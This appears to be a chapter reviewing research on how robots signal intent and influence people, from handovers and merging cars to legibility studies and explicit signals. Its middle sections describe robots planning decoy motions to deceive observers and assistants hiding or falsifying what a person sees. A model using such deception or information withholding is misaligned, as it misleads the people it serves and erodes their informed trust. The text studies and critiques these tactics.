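Dragan and her collaborators used this model for handovers. Someone taking a mug from a robot tends to grasp it in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if she then has to twist her arm or change her grip to put it on a shelf. The robot can't choose her grasp, but it can influence it by how it holds the mug. The discomfort scores in this table are invented.

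| How the robot holds the mug | How she grasps it | Discomfort when taking it | Discomfort when putting it down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards her | By the handle | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Handle towards her | By the body | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Handle turned away | By the handle | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Handle turned away | By the body | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A robot that expected a perfect collaborator would rate the two ways of holding the mug equally, because the best total is 3 in both. A robot using the short-sighted model predicts that she will take the handle if it points towards her, for a total of 9. It therefore turns the handle away, so that the easiest grasp now is also the one that suits her at the shelf.

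Neither model suits traffic, where the other driver has her own aims. The third model gives her a separate reward, $R_H$, which the robot learns in advance with inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that she makes a *best response*, the action that serves her best if she takes the robot's plan as fixed:

$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0,u_R,u_H)$$

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0,u_R,u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

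The robot solves a nested optimisation. In the inner problem, it predicts how the person would respond to each plan it might follow. In the outer problem, it chooses the plan with the highest reward for itself, given that response. It carries out the first action of that plan, observes what happens and plans again.

### Merging and backing up

Suppose a car wants to move into a lane where a driver is coming up from behind. The table gives invented rewards.

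| The car's plan | If she keeps her speed | If she eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | 5 for her, 0 for the car | 3 for her, 0 for the car |
| Move over | −20 for her, −20 for the car | 3 for her, 4 for the car |

A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle assumes she will keep her speed, so it never moves over. Dragan notes that cars that plan this way may never merge on a motorway. The nested planner predicts that she will slow down rather than crash, so it moves over and gains 4.

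In another case, the car and a driver met at a junction, and the car's reward was higher if the driver went first. The car began to back up, although nobody had programmed it to. To see how optimisation can produce this, suppose crossing is worth 3 to the driver, minus a penalty for passing close to the car, and waiting is worth 0. If the car stays at the line, the penalty is 4, so crossing is worth −1 and she waits. If the car backs up two metres, the penalty falls to 1, so crossing is worth 2 and she goes.

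Dragan points out that backing up in effect signals to the driver that she can go. But the planner chose it for the two metres of extra room and gave no weight to reassuring her, because the model assumes that she already knows the car's plan. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues make this assumption explicit in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), where they can derive the nested planner from a more general model only by letting the person see the robot's next actions in advance.

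The assumption can also make merging risky. A driver who doesn't know the car's plan may mistake its first sideways drift for careless steering and not slow down. With the rewards in the table, merging has a lower expected reward than staying in lane if more than one driver in six doesn't slow down.

Dragan reports a driving simulator study in which the car got significantly more reward with the nested planner than with a planner that treated people as obstacles. The study measured the car's own reward, so it doesn't show whether the other drivers were better off.

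### Carrying something together

Two partners carrying a table past a pillar have to go round the same side, though either side will do. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, built a controller for a robot that works with a person to carry a stick past an obstacle without speaking. The robot estimates how unsure the person is about their route and acts to reduce that uncertainty, rather than assuming that she knows its plan.

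The controller describes a route by the side on which the stick passes each obstacle, so $m$ obstacles give $2^m$ possible routes. To see which one is emerging, it adds up the angle through which the stick has moved around the obstacle and divides by a full turn to get a winding number $w$. The starting probability of passing on the right is $0.5+2w$, limited to between 0 and 1. If the stick has gone an eighth of a turn round on the right, that probability is 75%. The controller then updates it using both partners' latest movements:

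$$P(\text{route}\mid a,u)\propto P(a\mid \text{route})\,P(u\mid \text{route})\,P(\text{route})$$

Here $a$ is the person's movement and $u$ is the robot's. Suppose both routes are equally likely at first, and the person takes a step that is three times as likely if they are going left. If the robot then takes an equally informative step to the left, the odds in favour of left rise to 9 to 1 and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. If it steps to the right instead, the two steps cancel out as evidence and the entropy stays at 1 bit. The controller penalises entropy, as well as closeness to the obstacle and distance from the goal. It therefore tends to follow the person's preference if they have shown one, and to commit early to a side if they haven't.

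Yang and Mavrogiannis tested it with 24 people aged 18 to 29, in a 2.8 by 5.6 metre area with one small obstacle in the middle. Each person carried the stick three times with each of three controllers, starting beside, behind or in front of the robot. One comparison controller was the same planner without the entropy cost. The other used a neural network trained on human demonstrations to predict the stick's path, which the robot then followed. A trial succeeded if the pair reached the goal without hitting the obstacle, leaving the area, or lifting or dropping the stick.

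| Controller | Successes out of 72 | Average time when successful | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) | Fluency (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the entropy cost | 71 | 28.5 seconds | 6.06 | 2.15 | 5.73 |
| Without the entropy cost | 64 | 28.9 seconds | 5.15 | 2.86 | 4.64 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 37 | 25.0 seconds | 4.02 | 3.22 | 3.67 |

With the entropy cost, the robot swung out earlier and took a wider path round the obstacle. People rated it significantly better than both alternatives on all three scales. The researchers report no significance test for the success rates. The network was also at a disadvantage, because it sometimes predicted impossible orientations for the stick and the researchers could use only its predicted positions. The comparison with the same planner without the entropy cost is more telling. That robot often drove straight at the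 obstacle and then tried to pass it on the opposite side from its partner.

Both versions of the planner assumed that the person would keep moving at her current velocity, so the improvement must have come from making the shared route clear sooner, not from predicting her reactions. The clearer robot did not make people walk more smoothly, perhaps because its top speed of 0.3 metres per second forced them to keep stopping to wait for it anyway. Several participants also said they couldn't tell whether the robot had understood what they were trying to communicate, so making the route clearer did not show them that it had noticed them.

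### Why influence fades

So far the person has met the robot only once or a few times. A commuter who merges alongside the same kind of car every morning will learn its habits. To study this, Sagheb and colleagues had people face a simulated car that used the nested planner in 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The car was rewarded for slowing the participant down and penalised for collisions, and it planned each encounter as if it were the first.

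Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so that any later improvement would not just reflect better driving. By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at the beginning, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded in the first place. The drivers also made significantly more progress along the road.

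The earlier junction game suggests why. A driver did equally well by going or waiting when the other car went about 15% of the time, so she should go only if she is more than about 85% sure that it will give way. She isn't that sure when she first meets a robot car. But a robot car that avoids collisions has to brake whenever she insists on going, and after seeing it brake a few times she knows that it will. The nested planner keeps threatening to go because its model of her doesn't account for this learning.

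The experiment may overstate how quickly this happens on real roads. Participants earned points for making progress, lost only points if they crashed, and faced a car that was set up to get in their way. A commuter in a real car risks more by testing whether the other car will brake.

Sagheb and colleagues' solution is a model in which the person's way of responding can itself change:

$$a_H^t=\pi_H(s^t,z^t)$$

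$$z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,z^t,\phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,\phi^t)$$

Here $s$ is the physical situation, $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions, and $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. $\phi$ is the set of rules by which she changes strategy, such as slowing down whenever the car merges. The last line lets the rules change too, so that after several merges she may start to speed up and close the gap. The robot can see $s$ but has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from her behaviour. It then chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. Exact solutions are rarely practical, so the researchers used approximations.

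They tried a simple approximation on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while the drone repeatedly crossed their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. With the nested planner, the drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The new controller earned extra reward for keeping people unsure of its objective. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way at a longer distance and at a shorter one, and it spent significantly less time backing away from people. This study provides less support for the idea that influence fades. With the nested planner, the drone backed away more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

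In a larger test, 20 people used the driving simulator, and each met each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at a junction. One car used the nested planner, another used the same planner with random jitter added to its actions, and the third used a close approximation to the full model. All three influenced people at first, but only the third still did so at the end. The third car also had fewer collisions than the other two at the junction, but on the highway it had about as many as the car with jitter. Jitter may have failed because a slightly wobbly path doesn't hide whether the car will eventually give way.

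### Unpredictability and trust

Participants in that study found the most influential car the hardest to predict. The junction game shows why being unpredictable helps the car but lowers the combined gain of car and driver. If the car gives way at random four times out of five, a driver who knows this is only 80% sure that it will give way next time. She needs to be 85% sure before she goes, so she always waits. The car usually waits too, so most encounters end in a stand-off. Together they gain 3 when one goes and the other waits, but nothing when both wait, so they average only 0.6 per encounter.

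Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, try to limit this cost. Their controller, BAIT, estimates the probability $\phi$ that the driver assigns to the car giving way. (In the previous model, $\phi$ stood for her rules.) It then combines two costs, one for losing influence and one for losing trust:

$$C=\beta\,C_{\text{infl}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

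$$C_{\text{infl}}=w_e\big(1-H(\phi)\big)^2+w_d\,\phi^2$$

$$C_{\text{trust}}=w_e\,H(\phi)^2+w_d\,(1-\phi)^2$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the driver's belief, and $\beta$ sets the balance between influence and trust. The weight on uncertainty, $w_e$, is much larger than the weight on which way she leans, $w_d$. With Mun and colleagues' weights and entropy in bits, the costs are as follows.

| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Cost to influence | Cost to trust |
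|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence cost is low when the driver can't tell what the car will do, and the trust cost is low when she can. The trust cost is almost as low when she is nearly certain that the car will push in front of her as when she is nearly certain that it won't. So "trust" in this formula means predictability, and the researchers had to ask people separately whether they trusted the car.

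The adaptive version of BAIT switches between the two aims from one encounter to the next. It aims for influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded, or if it estimates that the driver is more than 70% sure the robot will give way. Otherwise it aims for transparency. In either mode, the planner effectively rules out manoeuvres if the estimated risk of a collision or a failed merge is too high.

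Thirty people drove against three versions in a simulator, with 20 merges for each. The table gives median ratings out of 7.

| Version | Trust | Comfort | Tension or unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always transparent | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Always unpredictable | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People took advantage of the transparent car and made more progress against it as the merges went on. The adaptive car held them back significantly more than the transparent car did, and about as much as the unpredictable one. People also trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the unpredictable one. Mun and colleagues conclude that adapting preserves trust, but the adaptive car's median trust rating of 3 is below the midpoint of the scale, so more accurately, it lost less trust. They also ran the controller on a real vehicle, which merged in front of a human driver ten times in a row. This test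 shows that the method is fast enough to use, but not what a wider range of drivers would think of it.

A car might avoid the conflict by being predictable and firm. In simulation, Mun and colleagues found that such a car held drivers back no better than one that predictably gave way. They conclude that the car's influence depends on its predictability, whether the driver expects it to give way or push in. However, they had programmed their simulated driver to become aggressive after being fairly sure of the car's behaviour for several seconds, even if she was sure that it would push in. In the junction game, a driver who is sure the car will push in should wait. The user study didn't include a firm, predictable car, so it remains unknown whether people would exploit one.

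The conflict also depends on the person and the robot having different goals. When they were carrying a stick together, making the robot's route clearer improved their results and people's opinion of the robot.

### Making people believe the wrong thing

An unpredictable car keeps information from people. A planner with an observer model can also give them false information, as Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, showed with robots that conceal their goals. The planner picks a decoy and maximises the probability that the observer assigns to it along the path:

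$$\xi=\arg\max_{\xi}\int P(G_{\text{decoy}}\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

When there are only two possible goals, this amounts to minimising legibility. If the arm in the two-bottle example is reaching for the right-hand bottle but first swings left through (−2, 2), the person will be 80% sure that it is reaching for the left-hand one. Swinging left makes the path 18 centimetres longer than the straight one, compared with 4.5 centimetres for swinging right through (2, 2), because the arm has to come back across the table. A deceptive robot therefore needs a looser limit on path length than an honest one.

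Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, compares the decoy with two other strategies that people had used when asked to deceive. The first alternates between suggesting the true goal and suggesting the other goal. The second, an ambiguous path, keeps the two goals as equally likely as possible until late in the movement. In an online study, 313 people watched part of a disc's path, guessed its goal and rated their confidence. The decoy path misled them most, followed by the ambiguous one. Another 120 people watched videos of HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier legibility study, and guessed wrong significantly more often when it took a decoy path than when it reached directly.

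Many of those who guessed wrong had reasoned sensibly, using the principle of rational action. They said that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it had been reaching for the other bottle. Some kept their guess even after the arm had turned towards the real target, and explained the turn as an adjustment of its angle.

Dragan then had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot did. After two rounds of predictable reaches, the robot used a decoy path. Seven people thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three blamed the odd movement on the arm's mechanics. Afterwards, participants rated the robot significantly higher as an opponent and significantly lower for trustworthiness. One person who recognised the trick trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules.

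Repeated deception would also spoil the robot's honest signals. If the person thinks that half of the robot's swings are decoys, she learns nothing from a swing to the right, and her belief stays at 50%.

The same calculation can help a designer prevent accidental deception. An arm that swings left to keep its elbow clear of a chair may mislead people as much as one that swings left to deceive them. A planner with an observer model can detect that the path makes the arm appear to be reaching for the wrong bottle, and search for another path.

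### When a helpful assistant hides something

A decoy serves the robot at the person's expense. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's aims would ever have reason to restrict what she sees. They extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to cases where the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world.

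An action interferes with the person's observations if the assistant could have had the same effect on the world, and earned the same immediate reward, while giving her strictly more information. Emmons and colleagues prove that a helpful assistant can have reason to interfere when the two work together, and they find three such reasons. If she were perfectly rational and deciding alone, free information could never harm her, because she could ignore it.

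One reason is that the assistant knows something it has no other way to convey. In the paper's example, a person is choosing from a list of versions of a software package. The assistant can see which versions will work with her other software and she can't, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best strategy is to remove every version that won't work, so that any version she picks will. A robot that cleared away the cracked mugs before someone reached for one would be doing much the same.

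Whether this deprives her of information depends on what she knows. She learns less from a shorter list than from the full one if she doesn't know how the assistant chooses what to remove, but more if she knows that it removes only incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the assistant's whole policy, taking into account what a person who knew the policy could infer. They prove that at least one best pair of strategies always avoids interference in this second sense.

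Another reason is to learn what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built around graphics chips. If it makes one of the first two look like a graphics machine, it will learn from her choice which kind she prefers. This means showing her something false, whereas the shortened list only left things out.

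The last reason is that people make mistakes. In another example, a person must choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the person is noisily rational, with a $\beta$ of 1, the outcomes are as follows.

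| What she reads | What the better option is worth, as far as she knows | Chance that she picks it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual gives her 3.86 on average over the two cases, so the assistant does slightly better, by less than 2%, if it shows her the summary. The gain arises because noisily rational people are careless when little is at stake, and she can't tell from the summary when that is. It doesn't depend on the summary being easier to read. An assistant that relied on this model could withhold the manual from someone who would have read it carefully.

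Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between products, in which the person could see one feature of each product and the assistant could see another. Hiding a product let the assistant pass on what it knew but wasted what the person knew. The more information the assistant had that the person lacked, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

### Informing or manipulating?

These studies suggest several ways to tell whether a robot is informing people or manipulating them. Emmons and colleagues check whether a person's beliefs stay calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They show that someone who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated even when the assistant interferes with what she sees. She is less certain but not systematically wrong, so they don't call this interference deception.

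People on a street or in a kitchen, though, rarely know a robot's policy. Someone who knew that an arm always moved towards the wrong bottle first would correctly infer which bottle it was going to pick up, so even this misleading movement would leave her beliefs calibrated. A designer therefore needs to check the beliefs people form from what they actually know.

Another useful test is whether the behaviour would still work if people knew the rule behind it. A path that bends towards the robot's real goal would work at least as well, but a decoy would fail.

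Sagheb and colleagues say that a robot influences someone if it earns more reward and that person behaves differently as a result. This definition does not consider whether the person is better off, so it covers both a considerate merge and a trick. The handover planner, by contrast, minimised the person's own discomfort.

| Behaviour | Are people's beliefs accurate? | Would it work if they knew the rule? | Who is it meant to benefit? |
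|---|---|---|---|
| Bending a reach towards the real goal | Yes, if the observer model fits them | Yes | Both |
| Turning a mug's handle away | Yes | Probably | The person |
| Moving over so that a driver eases off | Yes, if the car completes the merge | Yes | Mainly the car |
| Giving way at random | Yes, but uncertain | Yes | The robot |
| Reaching towards a decoy | No | No | The robot |
| Removing incompatible software from a list | Only if they know the rule | Yes | The person |
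| Showing a false choice to learn a preference | No | Perhaps | The person |

The answers to the three questions don't always match. A car that gives way at random doesn't deceive anyone who knows it does this, yet people had little trust in the car that was always unpredictable. A decoy creates a false belief, but players who have agreed to a game may consider the decoy fair. The false choice between computers is meant to help the person, but many people would still object to it.

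Another test, suggested by Emmons and colleagues' proofs, is whether the robot could have achieved the same thing openly. The first two reasons for interference disappear if the assistant and the person can communicate freely. In practice, communication takes time and people misunderstand each other, so an assistant might still have reason to shorten a very long list. But with only ten versions of a package, it could leave them all visible and mark the ones that won't work. The person would get the same help, and she could still choose a marked version if she knew the assistant was wrong.

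## Testing whether people understood, and when to add lights, sound or words

A robot can often signal its intent explicitly, like marking the software versions that won't work, by switching on a light or saying a few words. Before adding such a signal, a designer needs to know whether people already understand the movement. An observer model only predicts what people will conclude, and each of the usual ways of checking with real people is incomplete.

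### Stopping the video

The study with the dot, HERB and the human used a common test, in which people stop a video as soon as they think they know the goal. A wrong answer scored 0. The maximum score, for an instant correct answer, seems to have been 10, since random guesses would average 2.5.

A score like this can favour rash answers. Someone who guessed as soon as the video began would be right half the time and average 5, while someone who waited until she was certain, six tenths of the way through, would always be right but score only 4. Participants averaged 5.73 on the less legible paths, far above 2.5 but only a little above the average for guessing immediately.

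Dragan points out another flaw, which is that giving 0 for a wrong answer assumes the person would stay wrong, although everybody knows the goal by the time the hand arrives. She therefore also estimated the chance of a correct guess at every moment of the video, assuming that each participant started at 50%, moved steadily towards the answer they gave, and then moved steadily to 100% at the end. The estimated chance was higher throughout for people watching the legible paths, so their advantage did not come from the scoring.

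People who choose when to answer can also avoid seeing the part of the movement that would confuse them, as they did in the experiment on limiting exaggeration.

### Guessing at a fixed moment

The alternative is to stop the video at the same point for everyone and make them guess. Many may then be right by luck. If 70% of people name the right bottle out of two, perhaps 40% knew and half of the other 60% guessed correctly. Asking how confident they are helps to separate the two groups, and Dragan counted a confident wrong answer against the path. A single pause also tests only one moment of the movement. To track how beliefs change, a researcher needs several pauses, preferably with different people at each, because someone who has already named a bottle may stick to it.

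If the only possible answers are the two bottles, a person who thinks the arm has broken down still has to name one of them. Researchers can add "neither goal" as an answer or, as Dragan did, ask separately how strongly people believe the arm is reaching for neither. Both methods detect when people have ruled out the two bottles, but not what they think is happening instead. It's worth asking at least a few people to explain that in their own words, as the five people who described HERB's expected reach did.

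### Measuring how people move

Nobody can pause a robot in a corridor to ask a pedestrian what she thinks, at least not without spoiling the encounter. Goyal and colleagues instead used tracked positions to work out when each person and the robot had settled how to pass. At every moment, they calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity. If $p$ is the robot's position relative to the person and $v$ is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest is

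$$\tau=\max\!\left(0,\,-\frac{p\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)$$

and the distance between them at that time will be $\lVert p+\tau v\rVert$. The encounter counts as settled once this predicted distance rises above 80 centimetres and stays there until they pass. Moving the threshold anywhere between 60 centimetres and a metre left the ranking of the controllers unchanged.

Suppose the robot and the person are five metres apart, approaching each other at a combined speed of 1.4 metres per second, and she is 20 centimetres to one side of its line. If both go straight on, their centres will pass within 20 centimetres of each other, so they will collide. If she starts drifting further to that side at 0.2 metres per second, the predicted distance rises to about 90 centimetres, which resolves the encounter three and a half seconds before they pass.

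The calculation gives the same result if she walks straight on and the robot drifts aside, so a robot that moves out of the way early scores well even with someone who hasn't noticed it. Goyal and colleagues' separate estimate of who did the avoiding helps distinguish these cases. The robot's share never averaged more than about a quarter, so people made most of the adjustments.

Their other main measure, average acceleration, shows how much people had to speed up and slow down. It is a reasonable sign of effort, but someone who distrusts the robot and keeps very far from it may also walk smoothly. A task in which the right action depends on the robot's intent is a better test of whether people have understood that intent.

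### Making tea with HERB

Dragan's thesis describes an experiment that used a task of this kind. Eighteen people, only five of whom had a technical background, prepared tea orders with the robot HERB. HERB fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. The sooner the participant recognised which cup HERB was reaching for, the sooner she could start collecting.

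Each participant worked with three kinds of motion, in an order that varied between participants. Functional motion came from a planner that finds any collision-free path. Its paths are partly random, and the researchers chose the least legible from a small set. Predictable motion was efficient, and legible motion exaggerated the reach away from the other cup. All the movements took the same time, and HERB did not react to the participant's actions.

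Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the first two cups would come from the front and the last two from the back, so they had to work out the cup only for the first and third orders. The third was harder because the back cups were close together and further from the robot, while the front cups stood far apart.

On that order, participants recognised the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and took much longer with functional motion than with either. Seventeen of the 18 were faster with legible than with predictable motion. On the first order, with the cups far apart, the two did not differ.

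This advantage was smaller in the time people took to finish. Some recognised the cup early but looked back at the robot to make sure, which slowed them down as they collected the ingredients. The researchers found no significant difference in total time between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). That result may understate the benefit of legible motion because, judging by the reported statistics, the researchers appear to have treated the 54 test orders as if they came from 54 different people, which hides small but consistent gains. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, and if there were no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

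Looking back makes sense for someone who has to act on her guess. Suppose that starting on the right ingredients early saves her five seconds, while starting on the wrong ones delays her by fifteen (the numbers are invented). She should start only when she is more than 75% sure. For the straight reach towards one of two bottles, the observer model gives the correct bottle a probability of 60% after a fifth of the path, and reaches 75% only after about two fifths. Someone watching a video has nothing to lose by answering at the first hint. Video tests can therefore show that a movement contains useful information without showing that people will rely on it.

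People who take part in a task can also succeed without reading the robot's movement. One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order every round, and so recognised them almost immediately even when HERB moved erratically. People were also surprisingly willing to work beside the erratic arm. Dragan suspects that being in a laboratory made them trust it too much, in which case the study is weak evidence of how safe people would feel at home.

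### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Participants in the tea experiment rated functional motion worst on every scale. Their ratings of legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly on any scale, even the one for legibility, although nearly everyone had recognised the cup sooner with the legible motion. One reason is that the scale left little room for improvement. Participants rated how easy it was to predict what the robot was reaching for, and gave predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 and legible motion 6.61. When they had to choose, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion.

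People also seem to have judged the movement by how well the task had gone. Some called the legible reach "direct" or "efficient", although it was neither. Some said the predictable reach had first gone towards the wrong cup, which it hadn't. Ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (0.91), even though a planner has to trade one property off against the other.

A survey question can also be about the wrong thing. In the hallway study, Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they had been "quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". The answers did not differ significantly between the five controllers, although signalling a side had clearly led people to choose a way past the robot earlier. Everyone already knew the robot's destination, so a question about which side it would take might have revealed more. Distraction also makes ratings less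 informative, as people who were listening to a recording gave more uniform ratings, as though the robot had been fine.

Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people would want to work with the robot again, but they are a poor test of whether someone understood it when the researcher could have recorded what that person did.

### How many people to test

In the three-character study, the type of path explained about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02). Suppose a researcher wants to detect an effect of that size by showing one path to one group and another path to a second group of equal size. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real, with a 5% risk of finding one that isn't. The total number of people needed is roughly

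$$N\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{1-\eta^2}{\eta^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With η² = .02, the fraction is 49 and $N$ is about 385, more than most laboratory studies recruit.

With 20 people in each group, the chance of detecting the effect would be only about 14%. A significant result would be misleading, because the observed difference would have to be more than twice the true one to count as significant. A nonsignificant result, the usual outcome, would not be evidence that the two paths were equally clear.

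Showing both paths to everyone reduces the number of participants needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's scores on the two paths correlate at 0.5, about 100 people are enough. But people learn from the first path they see. Dragan found signs of this in a follow-up with 16 people. After watching HERB make one ordinary reach to a different place, 70% chose the efficient path as the one they would have expected, but earlier participants had shown no such preference.

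Detecting larger effects takes far fewer people. The limit on exaggeration explained about 20% of the variation in scores, and a comparison of two groups with an effect that large would need only about 34 people. Researchers can therefore save a lot of effort by testing the most ambiguous arrangement that people will encounter, where a clear path should make the most difference.

### Movement, lights, speech and text

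If people still misread the robot, it can tell them what it is about to do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on Spot, a four-legged robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten short clips from a set of 78. The clips showed the robot meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, turning, passing someone or starting to move. After each clip, participants chose one of six answers for what the robot would do next, then rated their confidence and their trust in the robot.

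People chose correctly about 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, 44% with body motion, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Picking one of six answers at random would give about 17%, so without a signal people did no better than chance. They were still fairly confident, at about 4.7 out of 7. With body motion they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. Measuring only confidence would therefore have made body motion look worse than no signal.

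The gap between text and body motion is probably smaller in practice than in these figures. The text display read "TURNING LEFT" or "TURNING RIGHT", and the answer options included "Turn Left" and "Turn Right", so participants could match the words without thinking about the robot. The researchers had also enlarged the display in the videos, and participants didn't have to read it while walking. The researchers acknowledge that online video may overstate how well explicit signals work.

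For the body motion, the robot followed the same route in every version of a scene and added gestures, such as leaning into a turn, stretching forward or crouching to give way. Cohen and colleagues had not optimised any of these for clarity, so they differ from the legible motion that a planner produces. A crouch doesn't help the robot to get anywhere, so it is closer to an explicit signal than a bent reach is, and people have to guess what it means. The 44% therefore applies to this set of gestures and doesn't set an upper limit on what movement can convey.

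Combining signals that agreed did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone, though two explicit signals together gave the highest confidence, about 6.1. Confidence fell when signals contradicted each other, and fell further when the body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals disagreed. Trust did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect effects down to an η² of about .025, so 210 people watching ten clips each were slightly too few to reliably detect an effect as small as that of the legible paths in the three-character study.

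### The same signals in a museum

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues tested how well results from videos hold up when people meet the robot (*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, 2026). Their wheeled robot communicated either with a strip of lights or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which turned its head, pointed and usually spoke. They analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors who saw the robot at a museum in Munich.

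People interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online but only 35% in the museum, and the drop was steepest for the lights. Like the online participants, the museum visitors only watched, in groups of 5 to 30, so the demands of taking part can't explain the drop. Noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles probably contributed. The online participants could also replay the videos, whereas the visitors saw each message live.

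Across both settings, people understood the humanoid better than the lights for all three messages in the table, but the gap was much smaller when something had gone wrong.

| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to turn | 33% | 77% |
| The robot wants attention | 39% | 85% |
| Something has gone wrong | 77% | 91% |

People understood the lights best when they signalled an error, because red is a familiar warning. To show that it was turning, the robot swept a yellow light along its side like a car's indicator, but most people didn't recognise this on a robot.

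In another scene, an obstacle blocked the robot's way. The researchers counted "an error occurred" as the right interpretation, and 77% of people chose it when they saw a flashing red light. Only 54% did when the humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it, and 28% when it pointed without speaking. Speech clearly helped the humanoid, but the humanoid may have scored lower than the light because of the answer choices. None of them mentioned a blocked path, and someone who had just heard a request for help could sensibly choose "tried to get attention".

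Schreiter and colleagues compared two complete packages, so they can't separate the effects of pointing, head movement and speech, except where they removed the speech. They also didn't test whether a clearer route alone would have signalled the turn.

### Combining movement with a signal

A robot can combine clear movement with explicit signals. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) describes a planner that chooses the two together. It predicts how a person will respond to the robot's movement and to a vibration from a device they wear, then picks the combination with the highest expected reward. One long vibration means the robot will go first, and three short pulses mean the person can.

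Twelve people repeatedly crossed a room while the robot crossed their path at a right angle. Sometimes the robot would give way and sometimes it would go first, and people didn't know which to expect. The researchers recorded whether each person passed in front of the robot, which was right only if it was giving way.

| What the robot did | Passed in front when it meant to give way | Passed in front when it meant to go first | Trust (out of 7) |
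|---|---|---|---|
| Planned its movement and could send vibrations | 94% | 11% | 6.58 |
| Planned its movement only | 72% | 50% | 4.58 |
| Only avoided collisions | 33% | 55% | 3.33 |

Planned movement made it much clearer that the robot was giving way, because the robot slowed down earlier than one that only avoided collisions. It hardly helped when the robot meant to go first, because a robot that keeps its speed may just not have slowed down yet. Adding the vibration made it clear which of the two the robot intended.

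How much people learned from movement alone also depended on how they walked. Bold participants stepped forward, saw the robot slow down and learned what that meant. Timid participants hung back, so the robot sometimes had no reason to slow even when it was going to give way, and they never saw the slowing they were waiting for.

These are strong results for a familiar signal in a simple situation. Che and colleagues had taught participants what the vibrations meant and checked that they could tell them apart. Each condition began with ten practice crossings, after which participants learned what the robot had intended. A stranger in a shopping centre would have neither the device nor the training. The researchers point out that the trust ratings came from a single question.

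Che and colleagues also gave the planner a small penalty for every vibration, so that it would not communicate too much. In simulation, it signalled only when the robot and the person would reach the crossing point at about the same time. If one was clearly going to arrive first, the planner did not signal, because it predicted that both would know who should go.

For example, suppose a misunderstanding delays people by ten seconds on average, a signal prevents it, and each signal annoys them as much as a one-second delay. If 30% of people would misread the movement, the signal is worth sending because it saves three seconds per person on average. If only 5% would, it saves half a second, which is less than the annoyance it causes.

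### What each channel is good for

The best argument for explicit signals is that they can convey things that no path can. A robot can bend its reach to show which cup it is reaching for, but it needs an explicit signal to explain that the café has run out of milk. Words also don't depend on what people think the robot is trying to minimise, which is where predictions about HERB went wrong. A signal can also announce a plan before the robot moves, so the robot doesn't have to take a detour to show it.

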